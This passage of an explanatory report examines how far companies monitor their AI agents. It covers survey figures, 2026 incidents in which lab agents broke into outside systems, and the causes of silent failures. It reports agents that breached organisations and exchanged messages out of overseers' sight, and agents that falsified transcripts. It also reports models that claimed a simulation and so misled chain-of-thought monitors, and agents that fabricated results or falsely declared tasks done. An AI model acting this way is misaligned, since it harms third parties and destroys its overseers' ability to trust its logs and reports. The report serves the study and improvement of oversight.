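All these shares leave out agents the company does not know about. Suppose a company monitors 24 of the 30 agents on its list and reports 80%. If ten unlisted agents are also running in automation tools, the real share is 60%.

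Such agents seem to be common. An EY survey of September 2026 found that 26% of organisations could not detect unauthorised agents. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1% of the 750 enterprise leaders surveyed by the software company AvePoint could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The much higher figure of 82%, in Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, comes from a survey by an industry body. The figures are compatible, because a company that discovers an unknown agent can detect at least some of them.

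### Whether engineers can trace a failure

An organisation may have a monitoring tool and still be unable to work out what went wrong. Monte Carlo (2026), which sells data and AI observability software, comes closest to asking about this in its early 2026 survey of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 165 are what Monte Carlo calls builders, the engineers, developers and technical leads who build and run agents. The other 95 are engineering leaders, from directors up to chief technology officers.

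Among the builders, 47% say their systems are easy to trace end to end when something goes wrong. Most of the others piece together what happened from several tools and logs, or spend considerable effort tracing the failure by hand. Many of them can presumably reconstruct a run eventually, but engineers are unlikely to make that effort for a run that nobody has complained about.

The builders most often reported lacking visibility into the agent's behaviour (62%), including how it uses tools and what happens when agents interact.

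### Why 89% and 44% can both be true

The table sets out what each of the main figures counts.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | People who work with agents | Respondents with some observability | 89% |
| LangChain | As above | Respondents who run evaluations | 52% |
| New Relic, as Under30CEO reports it | 2,575 IT and engineering staff, some without agents | Respondents who monitor agentic systems | 44% |
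| Dynatrace | 919 leaders working on agentic AI | Respondents who use logging, metrics and traceability tools | 52% |
| Dynatrace | As above | Respondents who record comprehensive logs and traces as a check | 27% |
| EY | 1,754 senior leaders | Organisations with live monitoring on most or all agents | 52% |
| Gravitee, as t49qnsx7qt-kpanks quotes it | 750 technology executives and practitioners | Average share of a company's agents monitored or secured | 47.1% |
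| Monte Carlo | 165 builders | Builders whose systems are easily traceable end to end | 47% |

Part of the gap between LangChain's 89% and New Relic's 44% comes from companies that have no agents to monitor. Leaving them out raises New Relic's figure to about 64%, by the rough calculation above.

Much of the remaining difference between the surveys is probably due to who answered them. LangChain makes tools for building and tracing agents, so people who hear about its survey are more likely than most to use such tools already. New Relic's sample includes people from across IT who may know little about their company's agents. Some may answer "no" because another team does the monitoring.

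LangChain's figure also sets a low bar, since it includes any form of observability. If nine out of ten companies each trace five of their ten agents, and the tenth company traces none of its ten, then 90% of companies have observability but only 45% of agents are observed. Gravitee counted agents, which is the better explanation for the gap between its 47.1% and LangChain's 89%. If the nine companies then keep only one in ten of their traces from successful runs to save on storage, about 4.5% of all successful runs have a trace that anyone can read later.

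Companies can also record what an agent did without judging whether it was right. LangChain's two figures imply that at least 37% of its respondents have observability but run no evaluations. The online shop in the refund example could be one of them, with a complete trace of the wrong refund that nobody looks at.

### What a study of deployed agents found

Academic evidence is scarcer. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Most of the analysis covers the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. The researchers, mainly from universities but with some from IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, studied how teams build agents. They did not ask what share of runs leaves a trace, but their results suggest that people do much of the monitoring,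 which questions about tools can miss.

In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. For comparison, the refund run in the previous section had seven steps. About 74% of respondents use human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check the output. The next most common methods are model judges (52%) and rule-based checks (42%).

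One team in the interviews has an agent that diagnoses faults in live systems and recommends repairs, which an engineer carries out. Two other teams use a model as a judge, which scores its confidence in each output. An expert reviews outputs with low scores, plus a random sample of the rest in case the judge is confidently wrong.

A person who approves each result may catch errors that no dashboard would flag. But approval does not necessarily leave a record, and the person usually sees only what the agent presents. An employee asked to approve "$180, returned after 41 days, within the 60-day period" might well approve it. Records may also be incomplete. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 had built their own agent loop instead of using an outside framework, so their records contain only what their developers thought to log.

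Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation, so the 74% is 23 people, with a sampling error of about 15 points either way. Sixty answered the question about steps. Respondents could pick several evaluation methods, so their answers show only that 74% use human evaluation, although the paper's summary says they depend *primarily* on it. The researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks and at events for people who build agents. Agents may well run for longer now than they did in 2025.

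Other surveys suggest looser supervision. Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers about five kinds of AI, from chatbots to process automation. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half said that the systems their teams use can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. Some of this difference comes from the survey's broad definition of AI, since a conventional automation script may need no review because it always does the same thing. The article also notes that the managers were describing what they *believe* is running.

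Even a single report can be unclear about what it measures. Dynatrace's headline figure is that a human verifies 69% of agentic AI *decisions*, but according to the explanation underneath, humans validate decisions at more than two-thirds of *respondents'* organisations. That could be true even if each organisation checked one decision in a hundred.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

A sponsor that sells monitoring benefits from reports of a large gap, such as New Relic's finding that a quarter of organisations run agents unwatched, but it also benefits when a figure like LangChain's 89% gives buyers the impression that everybody else already has a tool. It would therefore be wrong to correct for bias by assuming that true coverage is always higher, or always lower, than sellers report. Sponsors probably influence the answers less than they influence which questions are asked and which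 results make the headline.

The wording of a survey question can change the result considerably. In Gravitee's survey, 88% of firms had experienced *or suspected* a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. In NeuralTrust's, one organisation in five had experienced a breach. EY's figure is 99%, but it includes mistakes that a control blocked before they had any effect. Even if all three figures are accurate, they are nearly useless for judging how well companies monitor agents, because a company with poor monitoring will report fewer incidents.

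The surveys also give different figures for problems discovered through customers. In Monte Carlo's survey, 52% of builders say they discover issues through customer complaints. In a survey for the security company Cequence, reported in Global Security Mag's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, a customer or partner gave the first sign of trouble at about 4% of organisations. Monte Carlo's figure covers any issue, while Cequence's covers agents that acted outside their permitted scope, behaviour that customers are less likely to see.

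Managers tend to describe their controls more favourably than engineers do, though the evidence is weaker than Monte Carlo's release suggests. Leaders were more likely than builders to report post-incident reviews (69% against 62%), explicit service targets (62% against 54%) and automated rollbacks or kill switches (62% against 52%). All three differences are in the same direction, but with 95 leaders and 165 builders, a difference of up to about 12 points could be chance, so none is convincing alone. Monte Carlo does not say whether the leaders and builders came from the same companies, so some of the difference may be between companies rather than ranks.

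Companies' confidence that they can monitor their AI agents is a poor guide to how much they actually see. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* gives more detail on the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, which was commissioned by the security company Token Security. Of these respondents, 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents, yet 41% had discovered previously unknown agents more than once. In a different Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 16% had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents. The two results do not contradict each other, because the second question was narrower and was about *high* confidence, but either result quoted alone would give a very different impression.

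In AvePoint's survey, 72% of respondents who were "very confident" of preventing unauthorised data access through AI had suffered such an incident in the past year, compared with 62% of those who were "extremely confident". Both rates are high. IDM's account of the survey gives no rate for people with little confidence, so we can't tell how much the confident groups gained from whatever made them confident.

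Measurements that do not depend on people's opinions of their own companies would help most. In one example, described in *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), the security company Orca analysed telemetry from more than 1,200 organisations that use its platform. However, Orca was studying the security of their AI software and cloud infrastructure, not how much of their agents' behaviour they record. Among Dynatrace's respondents, 26% use external audits or certifications to validate agentic AI, but none of the coverage figures here draws on the results of such audits. Pan and colleagues say they are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as their next step.

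Auditing coverage would not be technically hard. The auditor would list the agents using sources the agent teams do not control, such as the model supplier's bills and the credentials in use. They would then draw a random sample of completed actions from business systems like the payment ledger and check whether each action has a trace, whether the trace contains enough to explain the action, and whether a person or monitor examined it. The obstacle is access, since few companies would want to publish the result.

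Until someone does this, the surveys support only modest conclusions. Most large companies that run agents probably monitor them in some way. They probably monitor about half of the agents they know about, and have an unknown number of unlisted agents as well. Records good enough to reconstruct a run easily are probably even less common, but the two closest figures, Dynatrace's 27% and Monte Carlo's 47%, can't be averaged into an estimate because the surveys asked such different questions. The share of runs that anyone checks for correctness is unknown.

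## How long have failures gone unnoticed?

Surveys can show whether a company has monitoring tools, but incidents are a better test of whether the tools work, because the dates of a failure and its discovery show how long it went unnoticed. Several AI developers published such dates in 2026, mostly after their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

Four dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the operator (the company running the agent) noticed, when the operator told the affected party, and when the public learned of it. Reports that give only the first and last can make detection look slower than it was. In September, for example, Google confirmed a breach from a test in May. Readers can't tell from those two dates whether Google noticed the breach the same day or four months later.

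### From two hours to eight months

Most of the dates below come from the operators. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 on the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three breaches by its Claude models, and a later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. The delay is a range where an operator gives only a month.

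| Incident (2026) | Happened | Operator noticed | Affected party told | Became public | Delay before the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, internal data exposed | March | Within about two hours | – | Through a press report | About 2 hours |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 9 days from the start |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September | 6 to 11 weeks |
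| Anthropic, first three breaches | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |

Press accounts give different dates for the Medicare case. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* also puts it in June. If July were right, the delay would be a month shorter.

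The Meta case is the only one here from a company's everyday work. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, which opened large amounts of data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the agent itself as exposing the data, but a person took the last step. The exposure lasted two hours, though somebody may have noticed it sooner. Security teams already watch for this kind of fault, which may explain why Meta caught it so much faster than the other operators did.

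Even a delay of one day can be too long. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. To limit such damage, an operator has to notice the problem during the run. Anthropic could in principle have done so, since each of its runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

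### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

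OpenAI's alarm on 19 July was triggered by unusual activity on its own infrastructure that played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a conference talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Without Hugging Face's own detection, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to realise this.

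The other affected organisations mostly noticed nothing. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations covered by its first disclosure, and neither had detected the activity. Australian agencies did not detect the Medicare intrusion either, and the government has ordered an inquiry that will examine why. The Python registry is a partial exception, because its security systems removed the malicious package automatically. But the removal did not lead Anthropic to the run that had produced the package, and Anthropic found that run only in July.

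Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It found the fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation of the first three. OpenAI found the Medicare activity during a review of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what developers intended), begun after the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face's detection of the attack therefore led to the searches that uncovered five other intrusions. The long delays in the table depend largely on when the companies decided to look. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, some of these cases might still be unknown.

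### Recorded but not read

An operator can miss a failure because no record of it exists or because nobody reads the record. The first problem calls for better logging, and the second calls for people or monitors to examine the existing logs. Most of these incidents are of the second kind.

| Incident | Who noticed first | What record existed | Who was reading it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Unclear | At least the agent's written advice | The employee who followed it |
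| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Transcripts and messages between agents | Staff investigated some alerts, but OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning text concentrated on other work |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | Enough for that review to find the activity | Apparently nobody until August |
| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, in a later review | Transcripts of the runs | Nobody in real time |
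| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | Transcripts of the run | Nobody until August |

Anthropic's case is the clearest. It had transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found all three incidents by the day after it started searching them. The evidence from April had therefore been available for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner, and that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

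Occasional spot checks would probably have missed all three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. Reviewers would have done better to select runs by a warning sign, such as a connection to a public internet address in a test that was supposed to be offline.

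A full search can also fail if it covers the wrong files. Anthropic's first search used AI agents and missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, although it depends on a model from the same family having judged the flagged transcripts correctly.

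A monitor can have the relevant transcript and still misclassify it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that review finished runs by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts. They caught the other cases but missed the malicious package, because the model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A monitor that checked the sequence of actions would depend less on the model's explanation.

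At OpenAI, the agents left an unusually large record. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so reading even a few of these messages would have shown that something was wrong. OpenAI had long monitored chains of thought, but mainly where its staff used models for coding rather than in research tests like these.

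### Noticed but not stopped

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face excludes several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found agents were using the server to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

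The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and reported the security flaw to its developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began four days later.

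Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed the signs and failed to act on them. Both happened, but the failure to act matters more here because better detection alone would not have fixed it. Staff knew about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but nobody stopped the tests in response.

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate with hindsight, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Even if the estimate is right, the page would have come after the alert of 27 June and would have helped only if somebody had responded differently. OpenAI addresses this in its new rules by expecting teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

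### What the record leaves out

None of these incidents clearly involved unrecorded behaviour, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI found most of them by searching stored records, and such a search cannot find a run that was never recorded. Hugging Face could detect an attack without OpenAI's records because the attack affected its own systems. But an agent that gives a customer the wrong answer may leave no evidence outside its operator's records.

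The record of the Hugging Face intrusion also has gaps. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts as well as the messages, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from its data. Some of that activity may have been logged but not given to METR, because OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out omissions. There was also so much material that the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

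Agents had also altered some of the evidence. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and it is unclear from the two accounts whether they cover the same logs. Until that is clear, it would be unwise to assume that a complete transcript is accurate.

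METR's investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI's detection dates are therefore self-reported, as are Anthropic's. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

### From noticing to telling

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its notices three days after finding the first three breaches. In the Medicare case, OpenAI noticed the activity in August but didn't write to the Australian government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

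The notice went by email to a generic address. According to KBIA, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email and more than three months after the intrusion. The consequences were minor because the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, not patient records. But if it had taken passwords, the government would have had no reason to change them over the summer.

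Operators may also need time to understand what they have found. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models, because Claude had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It withdrew part of that explanation in September, after rerunning the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence and concluding that their reasoning had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation. Anthropic had read the right transcripts in July but trusted too much in what the model had written about its own beliefs.

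### What these cases can tell other companies

Apart from Meta's, these incidents come from AI laboratories' own tests and training. Ordinary companies rarely publish such timelines, so nobody can calculate a typical detection delay for enterprises from these cases. The cases also don't show how often agents misbehave at work, because in the Hugging Face and Anthropic tests, agents were told to break into systems and the laboratories had switched off safeguards that customers normally get.

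Those safeguards are a reason to expect faster detection in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Anthropic reports that its standard cybersecurity filters would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies ran these checks on their own products after the event. Anthropic's filters are designed to detect hacking, so they would be little help with an agent that applies an expired returns policy.

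Other differences suggest that enterprises detect failures more slowly. The laboratories had stored transcripts in bulk and could search hundreds of thousands of them within days, which many companies could not do. In Dynatrace's survey, only 27% of respondents said they record comprehensive logs and traces to validate their agents. Unrecorded failures are therefore probably more common in enterprises than these incidents suggest. The sample also contains only failures that somebody eventually found, so it excludes those still unnoticed, which may have the longest delays.

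How long a failure goes unnoticed also depends on its type. An intrusion can set off security alarms, and it has a victim who may notice it. The online shop's wrong refunds set off no alarm and have no such victim. A wrong refund made in the first week of a quarter could therefore go unnoticed for about three months, until the accountants' check, even if the shop has a complete trace of it.

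## Why does behaviour go unseen even where monitoring tools are installed?

The online shop could connect its refund agent to a good tracing tool that works as intended and still pay refunds under an expired policy for a whole quarter. Some of the reasons have to do with how agents fail, and others with how companies organise and pay for monitoring.

The NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems lists the widest range of these reasons. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and attendees' suggestions. The obstacles they found include scattered logs, a lack of correct answers to compare outputs with, drift, privacy, cost and a shortage of qualified staff. Workshops and literature reviews are good for finding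 obstacles but can't show how common each one is. The workshops also took place a year before the incidents of summer 2026.

### Wrong results that arrive with a success code

Conventional monitoring looks for errors, but an agent that takes a wrong action often produces none, and the services it calls can also fail without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to request data, by sending queries with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Ten of the 15 ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count of all records with the success code 200. One of these counts was 691 times too large. Some APIs also dropped filters with mistyped values or returned fewer records than requested. Overall,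 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way.

If the shop's policy search ignored a misspelt date filter, it would return every version of the returns policy, and the trace would show a successful search. Detecting the mistake takes extra queries whose results can be checked against each other. Suppose an agent queries a catalogue of 120 human samples to count those from the liver. That count plus the count from all other organs must equal 120. If the API ignores the organ filter, it returns 120 for both queries, so the sum is 240 and the check fails.

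Agents can still give wrong answers after a fault is detected, though. When Dip and colleagues planted such faults, agents built on seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. A model judge that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. When the judge could only advise, 71.2% of answers were still wrong, because agents usually reported the flagged number anyway. When the harness withheld any number that failed the check, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because agents then said they could not determine the count. These rates describe planted faults, not ordinary use, but they suggest that a warning alone may change very little.

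An agent's own account of a run can also hide a failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently stated a result they had never obtained in 6 to 26% of runs with a faulty tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly indicated the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state for the agent to report cut such answers roughly tenfold and gave operators a fixed flag to search for. Yet none of the nine production prompts audited in the study included instructions for this situation.

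A dashboard that counts tasks as complete when an agent says so will include tasks the agent got wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) covers agents that work on computer-aided design. Agents that had to produce the design in one go declared the task done on 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64% of those declarations were correct. There were 22 silent failures among these attempts, compared with 5 when agents were required to use tools and 4 when a separate checker was added.

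### Errors that surface later

An agent's error may not cause visible symptoms until many steps later, which *Towards an Agent Operating System* calls temporal displacement. For example, an agent may retrieve an outdated memory entry at step 3 and fail because of it at step 18. A monitor that checks one step at a time reports no problem at step 3, because the memory search worked, and raises an alarm at step 18, where there may be nothing to repair. An engineer then has to work back through 15 steps, and will recognise the cause only if the trace recorded the entry's age.

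Errors can pass between programs as well as between steps. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 scientific tools and found that information lost at the connection to a tool affected scientific outputs that still looked valid. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, and traced security omissions from one stage of the work into later ones. Its datasets focused on security, so this proportion is not a general failure rate.

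*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how long such errors last. It documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu runs himself. Nearly all of the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks kept passing. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them.

In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page among the system's stored news signals. The model then wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. In another, a component couldn't find a file and ran without its filter for five days. The problem was recorded in the component's log, but nobody read the entry. In addition, 67 of the monitoring checks had been running empty commands for months.

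Wu selected only silent incidents, so the 70% describes only how silent failures came to light. He classified the incidents with an AI assistant, which also drafted the paper under his supervision, and no independent reviewer was involved. More people might notice a strange output in a company than with a personal assistant, but a company also has more components between which an error can get lost.

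### No agreement on what to measure

Requests are a natural unit for monitoring a web server, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that agents have no agreed equivalent. A single model call is too small to judge, and a full run takes a lot of resources to analyse. Comparing many runs of the same task would show what is normal, but such repeats are rare in live use.

The wrong refunds are hard to see when a reviewer checks one step at a time, because each step looks reasonable unless the reviewer knows that the policy has expired. Looking across runs would work better. The share of refunds paid more than 30 days after delivery should have fallen to almost nothing after 1 April, and a chart would show that it did not. A drift alarm would probably miss this, because the agent's behaviour stayed the same when the policy changed.

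To spot mistakes, someone also has to know the right answer. Rao and colleagues report that in live use, correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable. Suppose the shop's agent handles 3,000 refund requests a week and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time employees. Checking a random sample of 100 would take just over eight hours, but if 1% of decisions are wrong, there is a 37% chance that the sample would contain no mistakes.

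Many companies do not measure the quality of their AI models' responses. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering, from practitioners to executives, in ten countries. Oxford Economics conducted the survey in February and March 2026 for Splunk, the observability vendor that Cisco owns. Of the respondents, 87% called monitoring AI a priority, but 54% had no clear business outcomes tied to it, and 56% could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses.

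The same survey asked about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents. Of the respondents, 85% said visibility into them was important, and 58% said they were effective at it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% said both that they were effective at seeing hallucinations and that they could not measure response quality. Those answers are hard to reconcile, so the 58% figure is probably too high. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), about half of the respondents said their observability tools were not built to watch AI.

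Teams that can't measure quality tend to watch what they can measure, such as response times. Workshop attendees called this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

### Logs in several places, some out of reach

Even complete records can be unusable if they are spread over many systems. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes AI pipelines in which a single user request involves five vendors. Timing is a further problem in the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, because messages between machines take time to arrive and nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant.

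A shared trace identifier solves much of this problem when programs pass it on, but few companies seem to use OpenTelemetry, the standard tooling. In the survey for Elastic's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report*, 11% of more than 500 IT decision-makers had it in production, up from 6% a year earlier.

Survey results differ on how fragmented the tools are. Cisco reports that 67% of respondents use a single observability platform. In Middleware's *The State of Observability 2026* (2026), a survey of 407 people in engineering and operations, 7.4% rely on a single platform and 46.7% run two or three tools at once. Part of the difference may come from companies that use other tools alongside one main platform, which could count as "single" in one survey but not the other.

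A company can combine its own logs, but it can't collect those a supplier keeps. If the shop rented a finished support agent, it might receive the chat transcript and the refund, but not the policy text that the agent retrieved. Installing another tool would not help, because the retrieval happens on the supplier's machines. Workshop attendees complained that they could not see what third-party applications did with their data. The supplier, in turn, may not know that the shop changed its policy on 1 April, in which case it couldn't recognise the refund as wrong even with the full trace.

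### Nobody's job

In Cisco's survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns AI monitoring and is accountable for it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). In addition, 42% said their main challenge was that another team was responsible for AI monitoring, which is harder to interpret. It may be that no team at these companies actually does the monitoring, or that another team does it well but doesn't share the results with the respondents.

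Divided responsibility hides failures because each team has only part of the evidence. In the shop, the platform team might run the tracing tool, customer support might own the agent, and finance might know the current returns policy. The platform team can see that the agent read "60 days" but has no reason to doubt it. Finance would spot the mistake but never opens a trace. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal API thousands of times a minute. Engineers would see a performance fault, while the security team would see what looks like an attack meant to overload the system. In a survey, 81% of respondents said monitoring AI had increased collaboration with security teams, which is some evidence that companies are closing this gap.

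It also matters who is responsible for responding to an alarm. Workshop attendees said the plan was unclear once someone had detected an anomaly. OpenAI's staff faced a similar problem in June 2026, when they found agents exchanging messages and let the test continue.

Qualified people are also scarce. BetaNews' *Observability data drives key decisions on customer experience and more* (2025) reports on Splunk's survey of the previous year, in which 47% of 1,855 respondents said monitoring AI had made their job harder and 40% named a lack of expertise as a challenge in getting ready for AI. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that reviewers need to understand the business as well as be able to sort alerts. A reviewer at a bank, for example, has to judge whether an agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

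Companies partly make up for the shortage by using agents to investigate failures. In the 2026 survey, 62% of respondents frequently relied on agents to find out why their systems had broken. More than half had no way to measure whether those agents were right, according to Help Net Security. Companies may therefore be relying on an unmonitored agent to explain what another agent did.

### AI use that nobody registered

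Monitoring tools cover only the systems that somebody has connected to them. Bandara and colleagues describe how unconnected systems arise. A developer calls a model supplier's API directly with a personal or team key, builds a prototype, and finds it useful. The prototype becomes part of a product without a security review, and nobody adds it to the company's list of AI systems. Adding a model takes a single API request, which is much quicker than any approval process.

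The same paper proposes finding such systems automatically, with an agent that scans the telemetry in two commercial observability products and registers any AI system missing from the list. This would catch systems whose developers set up tracing but did not register them. It can't catch systems that send no telemetry to those products, which are more worrying, so a company would also have to search network traffic and suppliers' bills. The paper is conceptual, was written by a group that includes people from industry, and does not show how many systems the method would find in practice.

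Personal accounts are even harder to monitor. Rao and colleagues note that employees who have an approved AI tool may still put some questions to a service on their own account or device. Neither the company's telemetry nor its bills would show this. The company could block the service on its own network, but not on an employee's phone.

Pressure to release widens these gaps. Attendees described a culture of moving fast even where mistakes have serious consequences, and pointed out that suppliers have little incentive to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. They also had trouble keeping up with vendors who add features to products already in use. If the supplier of the shop's chat software adds an agent that can issue refunds, the shop may be running it before anyone has decided what to record. Human review also can't keep pace with a growing number of users unless the company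 hires more reviewers.

### What it costs to record a run

The harness resends the whole context to the model at every step, so a log of full prompts grows much faster than the run.

Suppose a run has 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. A tool that logs the whole prompt at every step stores 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and 40,000 at step 20. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens. Storing only what each step added takes 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens. For a run of *n* equal steps, the full log is (*n* + 1)/2 times as large, which is 10.5 times here and about 50 times for a run of 100 steps.

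| What the company stores | Average tokens per run | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt at every step | 420,000 | Nothing |
| Additions only | 40,000 | The exact prompt, if the harness removed or shortened earlier text |
| Additions, plus the whole prompt at every fifth step | 140,000 | Some exact prompts between those steps |
| Whole prompts, for one run in ten | 42,000 | Nine runs in ten |
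| Additions only, for one run in ten | 4,000 | Nine runs in ten, and some exact prompts |

Keeping full prompts for one run in ten costs about as much as keeping only the new text from every run. A company that wants to save money should therefore stop storing duplicate text before it starts discarding runs. Sampling works for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but it is a poor way to investigate a complaint about a particular refund, because the run that handled it may not have been kept.

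When a log stores only the text added at each step, an investigator has to join the pieces from earlier steps to find out what the model read at step 15. If the harness had discarded the oldest text by then, including a rule about asking the user for confirmation, the reconstruction would still contain that rule, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. The harness can prevent this by recording every deletion and summary as an event, and by storing a hash of each full prompt so that investigators can check their reconstruction.

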